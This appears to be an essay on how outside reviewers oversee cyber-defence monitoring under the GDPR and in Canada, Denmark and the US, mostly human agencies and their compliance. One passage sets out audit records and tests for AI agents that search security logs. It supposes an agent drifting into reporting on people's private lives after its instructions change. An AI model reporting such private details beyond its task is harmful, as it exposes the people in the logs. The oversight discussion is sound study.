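Most cyber monitoring takes place inside companies, universities and hospitals, and no commission approves it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the main limits. *Incident Response* (Cormack, 2016) examines how the GDPR applies to the teams that detect and handle attacks. Andrew Cormack was chief regulatory adviser at Jisc Technologies, part of the organization that runs Britain's academic network.

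The regulation recognizes network security as a "legitimate interest", one of the grounds on which an organization may process personal data without consent. The organization must show that the processing is necessary for that interest and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Public authorities can't rely on this ground for their official tasks, so a national CERT generally needs its own law. Intelligence work for national security falls outside the regulation.

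Cormack argues that good incident response protects privacy, because an intruder who controls someone's computer can read all that person's files and follow everything they do. He accepts that teams need to keep logs of apparently routine activity so they can search the logs for signs of attacks discovered later, as the investigators at NCSA did.

In the example of the infected Alcoholics Anonymous website, the legitimate-interest test would probably let the security team search for employees who had visited the site, but not let a manager run the same search to find out who might have a drinking problem.

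Cormack also points out that most attacks come through hijacked machines. The "attacker" in a log is therefore usually another victim. The team should try to warn this person, who also has an interest in keeping the record private.

He concludes that existing practice largely satisfies the regulation. Teams typically remove victims' identities before they share a report, and mark it to show how far recipients may pass it on. Teams that ignore these markings lose other teams' trust and stop receiving information. This gives them a practical reason to behave well, but it protects the people in the logs only if other teams find out about the misuse.

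Each organization applies the legitimate-interest test to itself, which weakens the test. A data protection authority can check the result and impose a fine, but usually does so only after a complaint or a breach. Employees who don't know that their employer decrypts their traffic are unlikely to complain.

Cormack is most cautious about giving data to police or intelligence agencies. An organization that reports an attack expects the response team to use its data to improve security, and may stop reporting if the data turns up in an unrelated investigation. He suggests teams may need to decide on such sharing case by case, keep control of it themselves, and get the consent of the victim or whoever reported the incident.

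## Whether outside reviewers catch overreach

Employers mostly judge their own monitoring, but several national cyber agencies also answer to outside reviewers. Some approve monitoring in advance, and others inspect it afterwards. The reviewers' published reports are among the best evidence of how well agencies follow their own rules.

### The records a reviewer needs

If an analyst at a cyber agency looks up an employee's visit to the Alcoholics Anonymous website, the search returns the same record whether the analyst is tracing malware or doing the employee's manager a favor. A reviewer needs other evidence to tell why the analyst ran the search.

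| Record | What a reviewer can check | What to add for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Query log | Who searched for the employee, when and why | Every search the agent ran, what it received and what it reported |
| Sample of alerts | Whether an alert led to the search | Alerts that the agent dismissed |
| List of targets | Who added the site, and on what evidence | The agent's instructions and every change to them |
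| Deletion records | Whether the visit should still have been in the store | Copies in the agent's saved notes and in models trained on the data |

A reviewer also needs the power to stop a practice, or at least to take it to someone who can.

An agent's instructions matter as much as a list of targets. If someone adds a sentence asking the agent to note "anything unusual about the user", it may start reporting on people's private lives. The vendor can also change the agent's behavior by updating the model, so the log should record which version ran each search. A reviewer could then rerun the same tests after every change. In one test, the reviewer could add fictional employees to a copy of the logs, give them visits to health sites unrelated to the attack, and check whether the agent mentions those visits.

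### Canada's network sensors

Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) collects foreign intelligence and also defends government networks. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews CSE's work afterwards. NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Network-Based Solutions and Related CS/IA Activities* covers August 2019 to June 2021 and makes nine findings. NSIRA put the report online in May 2025, almost four years after the review period ended.

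The sensors copy all traffic into and out of a protected network, including emails and web browsing. One partner, Shared Services Canada, ran networks for about 90 government bodies. The reviewers read legal advice, logs, compliance reports and CSE's applications to the defense minister, and attended seven briefings or demonstrations. They left out CSE's host sensors. *The Committee's Assessment of the Cyber Defence Framework*, from NSICOP, a committee of parliamentarians, describes how these sensors extend CSE's defenses to individual devices. Leaving them out is a serious gap because records from those devices can be very personal.

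NSIRA found real protections. CSE treats everything from the network sensors as information about Canadians, so analysts may keep only what is essential for cyber defense and must record why. But one of the three reasons they can choose is "situational awareness", which could cover a lot, and CSE may keep the selected data for 10 to 30 years.

CSE also logs every query of its processed data for auditing. NSIRA describes the log but gives no results from testing it. A test would be valuable because CSE's foreign intelligence analysts can also search raw cyber data. CSE says they do so under its cyber defense mandate, but a reviewer would have to compare their searches with their stated reasons to check this.

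NSIRA mainly criticized CSE for giving the minister an inaccurate picture. CSE wrote in its applications that the sensors "may" collect private information about Canadians, when they were certain to. CSE also told the minister that it had the consent of the network's owner, Shared Services Canada, but that agency described the sensors to NSIRA as "black boxes". Shared Services Canada had no specific process for telling the departments on its network about the sensors, and at first it thought that the 2014 agreement requiring it to tell them was no longer in force.

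Of NSIRA's seven recommendations, CSE fully agreed with one, which would let the minister authorize more collection. It partly agreed with five and rejected one, in which NSIRA asked it to reconsider how the law limits its use of data from outside suppliers. CSE promised to update its agreements with Shared Services Canada and other partners, but maintained that its applications had been clear.

### The refusal that CSE worked around

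The dispute over suppliers began with Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve the minister's cybersecurity authorizations before CSE can use them. In May 2022 CSE asked to include security data from outside providers, which it said carried a low risk of intruding on Canadians' privacy. The minister agreed. In June the commissioner approved the rest of the authorization but not this part, because the law let the minister authorize access only to federal systems.

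CSE kept acquiring the data anyway. It argued that it needed no approval because getting data from a supplier didn't count as collecting it from the "global information infrastructure", the law's broad term for communications networks and the data on them. This resembles the American argument for buying flow records. NSIRA called CSE's decision "concerning" and its legal argument "tenuous". It also found that CSE looked for private information only after the data had arrived.

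CSE later accepted that searching one supplier's datasets was similar to collecting from the infrastructure, and said it was taking steps to keep private information out, but it still rejects the wider point. CSE's chief blamed the underlying problem on a "legislative drafting oversight", and NSIRA agrees that Parliament should change the law so that the minister can authorize such collection. The commissioner's refusal exposed the gap in the law but didn't stop the practice, because CSE decided for itself that it needed no approval.

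Outright refusals are rare. Lux Ex Umbra (2024), a blog that follows CSE, counted no refusals and five partial approvals among CSE's authorizations up to May 2024. Across CSE and Canada's domestic intelligence service, the commissioner refused one authorization in 2023 and cut back others because the proposed activities were too broad, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner.

The intelligence commissioner fully approved all four cybersecurity authorizations in 2024 (Lux Ex Umbra, 2025) and all five for systems outside the federal government in 2025 (Lux Ex Umbra, 2026). Narcity's *Intelligence commissioner decisions hit new high* quotes him as saying that the agencies have been "responsive to the issues I raise". That may explain the recent approvals, since an agency that knows his objections can avoid them in its next application.

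The legal test is also fairly easy to pass. The Intelligence Commissioner asks whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable, not whether he would have reached them himself. The owner of a system outside the federal government has to request CSE's help in writing, and an authorization lasts up to a year, according to another of the Commissioner's decisions.

The Intelligence Commissioner rules on one authorization at a time, so coverage can grow in steps that each look reasonable. In July 2025 he reviewed an authorization that had grown from one organization to three (Intelligence Commissioner, 2025). In November he reviewed one that covered the governments of Canada's three northern territories and added new activities for one of them (Intelligence Commissioner, 2025). Territorial governments run schools and health services, so the traffic on their networks can include messages from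 a large share of their residents.

The decisions do contain some useful scrutiny. The commissioner pointed out that detections of malicious events on federal systems nearly tripled in 2024 partly because of more scanning and new analytics at CSE. Without that context, the rise might seem to justify more monitoring.

### Deletion failures in Denmark

Denmark's Center for Cybersikkerhed ran sensors at public authorities and companies as part of the military intelligence service. An independent board, Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne, inspects how the center and the intelligence service handle personal data. It can demand any relevant material and has direct access to their systems, so they can't easily predict which records it will check.

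The board completed 11 of 12 planned inspections of the center in 2024. Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne's *Årsredegørelse 2024 Center for Cybersikkerhed* (2024) describes three problems:

- The center had kept data in one system about 12 months past the legal deadline.
- Two folders contained data that it should have deleted in January 2022.
- It couldn't say how much intercepted data another system held, or whether any of it was overdue for deletion, because it hadn't labeled the data.

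The center reported the first problem itself as the inspection began. It told the board that it was improving the process behind the second and had started investigating the third. The unlabeled data is the most worrying, because neither the center nor a reviewer can apply a retention cap to records whose age they don't know.

Center for Cybersikkerhed's *Redegørelse om data i sensornetværket* (2023) describes an earlier error. After a change in the law in 2019, the center applied the wrong deletion period to one authority's data. It discovered this by accident, and only in 2023, while checking whether it could recover deleted text messages.

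In 2025 the board also found 28 documents about people in Denmark in one of the intelligence service's test systems. The service had deleted them from its live system after an inspection the year before, but not from the test system. These were intelligence files, not sensor data, but a cyber agency that tests its software on real logs could make the same mistake. The service deleted the 28 documents and began to change its process. Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne's *Forsvarets Efterretningstjeneste Redegørelse 2025* (2026) also reports that the service had carried out three of the four changes outstanding from 2024.

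The board can't impose its reading of the law. If an agency rejects a recommendation, the defense minister decides. In August 2020 the board asked whether the center had to delete sensor data as soon as it finished investigating the related incident. A year later the minister ruled that this requirement hardly applied to sensor data. In August 2023 the board asked whether the ruling also covered copies on an employee's workstation. The ministry sent that question back unanswered in March 2025, and a newly appointed board chose not to resubmit it. The disagreement put this check on hold for more than a year and a half, because the board normally leaves a disputed matter alone until the minister decides.

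The published figures are still more informative than most. In 2024 the center recorded 1,727 security incidents, of which 1,650 had little or no effect or turned out not to be incidents. It passed data to outside organizations 143 times and to the rest of the intelligence service 16 times. Nobody is known to have complained about its use of personal data in 2024 or 2025, but the lack of known complaints is weak evidence of good behavior because people rarely complain about a search they don't know about.

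### Who will inspect Denmark's next network

The Danish government split up the center in August 2024. *Samfundssikkerhed under opbrud* (Behrndtz and Back, 2025) connects the decision to a debate about how to organize the country's cyber defenses as threats grew. The sensors and the operational defense work stayed with the intelligence service. Other parts went to a new ministry for public security and preparedness, where the board has no authority over data handling. The board had to drop one inspection in 2024 because the department it had chosen to inspect had moved to the new ministry.

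On August 4, 2025, the intelligence service decided to close the sensor network. In Forsvarsministeriet's *Spørgsmål nr. S 1333* (2025), a member of parliament cites a news report that the reason was a security risk. The board examined the plan and concluded that the shutdown increased the risk of breaking the deletion rules. It urged the service to delete the data left on the sensors as soon as possible, data that a review of only working systems would have missed.

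The new ministry, Ministeriet for Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab, plans another monitoring network and a cyber operations center, but says it needs legislation before it can collect the data. Unless that law gives the board or another reviewer access, outsiders won't be able to inspect the new network as they did the one it replaces. Even before the split, *Tilsyn med efterretningstjenester* (2022), from Denmark's national human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, questioned whether oversight met the country's human rights obligations.

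### American reviewers since January 2025

In the United States, much of the review happens inside the department that runs the monitoring. DHS publishes a privacy assessment of a program such as EINSTEIN, and its Privacy Office can later check whether the program follows that assessment. In 2012 the office found that EINSTEIN generally did, but recommended improvements to data retention and staff training. A 2013 executive order required the department's privacy and civil rights offices to assess federal cyber activities regularly and publish the results. These internal reviewers can catch a program that breaks its privacy commitments, but they are less likely to challenge commitments that were too weak to begin with, because their own department wrote them.

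The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is independent of the agencies it reviews. It can read classified files but can't order an agency to do anything. In 2014 it recommended ending the NSA's collection of nearly all Americans' phone records, and Congress ended it the following year. The Snowden leaks and a court ruling against the program also put pressure on Congress, so the board deserves only part of the credit.

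In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only one member. The board needs three to open a new formal review, so it can't begin one on how agencies use AI on security data. Two of the dismissed members sued. The government didn't accuse them of misconduct, but argued that the president could remove them at will. A judge ruled against the government in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

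In March 2025 DHS moved to close its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and two offices that handled immigration complaints. It said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After civil society groups sued, the department said it would continue the work the law requires, but with far fewer staff. DHS didn't close its Privacy Office.

The government's explanation for the cuts concerned immigration, but the civil rights office also assessed cyber programs, so the cuts weakened both kinds of review. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), from the Washington think tank New America, cites the DHS inspector general's finding that limited resources had already kept the department from properly monitoring its own AI between 2020 and 2023.

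Richman (2026), in *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*, reports that Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June 2026 that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong, clear safeguards. The losses at the oversight bodies support his concern, though they don't show that an agency has misused AI on security data.

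### What the AI inventory reveals and omits

US agencies also publish lists of their AI uses. Without CISA's 2024 list, the public would know much less about the machine learning behind EINSTEIN. Its entry on the tool gives the purpose, type of AI and stage of development, but not how many alerts are false, how many people the data covers or how often analysts look someone up.

Other tools don't appear among the official entries because, CISA explains, research projects and commercial products with built-in AI don't count as reportable uses. CISA still mentioned one such product, which applies data loss prevention rules, but a less open agency could have left it out. CISA also removed a planned tool for searching event data in investigations because the government's definition of an active use had changed.

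New America analyzed all 198 AI uses that DHS listed in its 2024 inventory. The inventory included questions about harmful effects, differences between demographic groups and ways to appeal, but DHS left them unanswered in 90% of cases. It reported complete or widely available documentation of the models for only 19% of the projects. Contractors were involved in nearly all the projects, and DHS reported how well the model performed for only 16% of the contracted ones. The inventory also excludes classified tools.

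How an agency classifies its own uses of AI matters more than these gaps, because the classification determines whether an outsider has to test the tool. Under the rules at the time, an AI system that affected people's rights or safety needed an impact assessment, real-world testing and an independent evaluation before deployment. DHS first put 33% of its uses in that category and later reduced the share to 20%. CISA put none of its own there, so the EINSTEIN detector didn't need an independent evaluation.

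### Whether reviewers can keep up

Reviewers depend on the agency for access. NSIRA says CSE only partly met its expectations for cooperation, mostly because of problems in the first half of the review. Denmark's intelligence service answered only 3 of its oversight board's 14 formal requests on time in 2025, and the late answers came an average of eight days after the deadline. Those delays are tolerable because the board can look in the service's systems itself, which a reviewer who sees only what the agency sends cannot do.

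Secrecy limits what the public learns even when the reviewer has full access. NSIRA's published report blacks out how long CSE may keep raw data and how long it keeps the query logs, so readers can't tell whether the logs last long enough for a useful audit.

British agencies reveal even less about their use of AI. Privacy International found that the government exempts them from many rules even when it does regulate, and concluded that they use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". That conclusion may be too harsh, because Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has an office that inspects the agencies and has technical advisers. But outsiders can't tell while so much of the agencies' use of AI stays secret.

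The third objection is that few reviewers can audit a model. The Danish board had nine employees in 2025 and a budget of about $1.6 million for overseeing several agencies. It mapped where the intelligence service uses AI and raised no concerns. The board can use such a map to decide where to look, but mapping doesn't test what the AI does. Japan's new commission will also need auditing skills to check the filter on cross-border traffic.

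But reviewers can achieve a good deal without examining a model's inner workings. After GAO's review, CISA began tracking how often its tool for removing personal data produces false positives. In March 2026, the US surveillance court ruled that using a filter to look for Americans counts as a search, and it didn't need to understand any software in detail to do so.

Finding a single improper search is much harder. A random sample of 300 searches has a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1 in 100. To have the same chance of catching one that affects 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to sample about 30,000, which is more than nine people can read closely. They could first check searches for politicians, journalists and the analysts' own relatives, or use an AI agent to compare every search with the case that was supposed to justify it.

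The reviewer's agent would also have a base-rate problem. If 1 in 10,000 searches is improper and the agent wrongly flags 1 in 100 proper ones, only about 1% of its flags will be correct. But these false alarms do less harm than a network detector's, because the reviewer can clear one by asking an official to explain the search, without looking further into the life of the person searched for.
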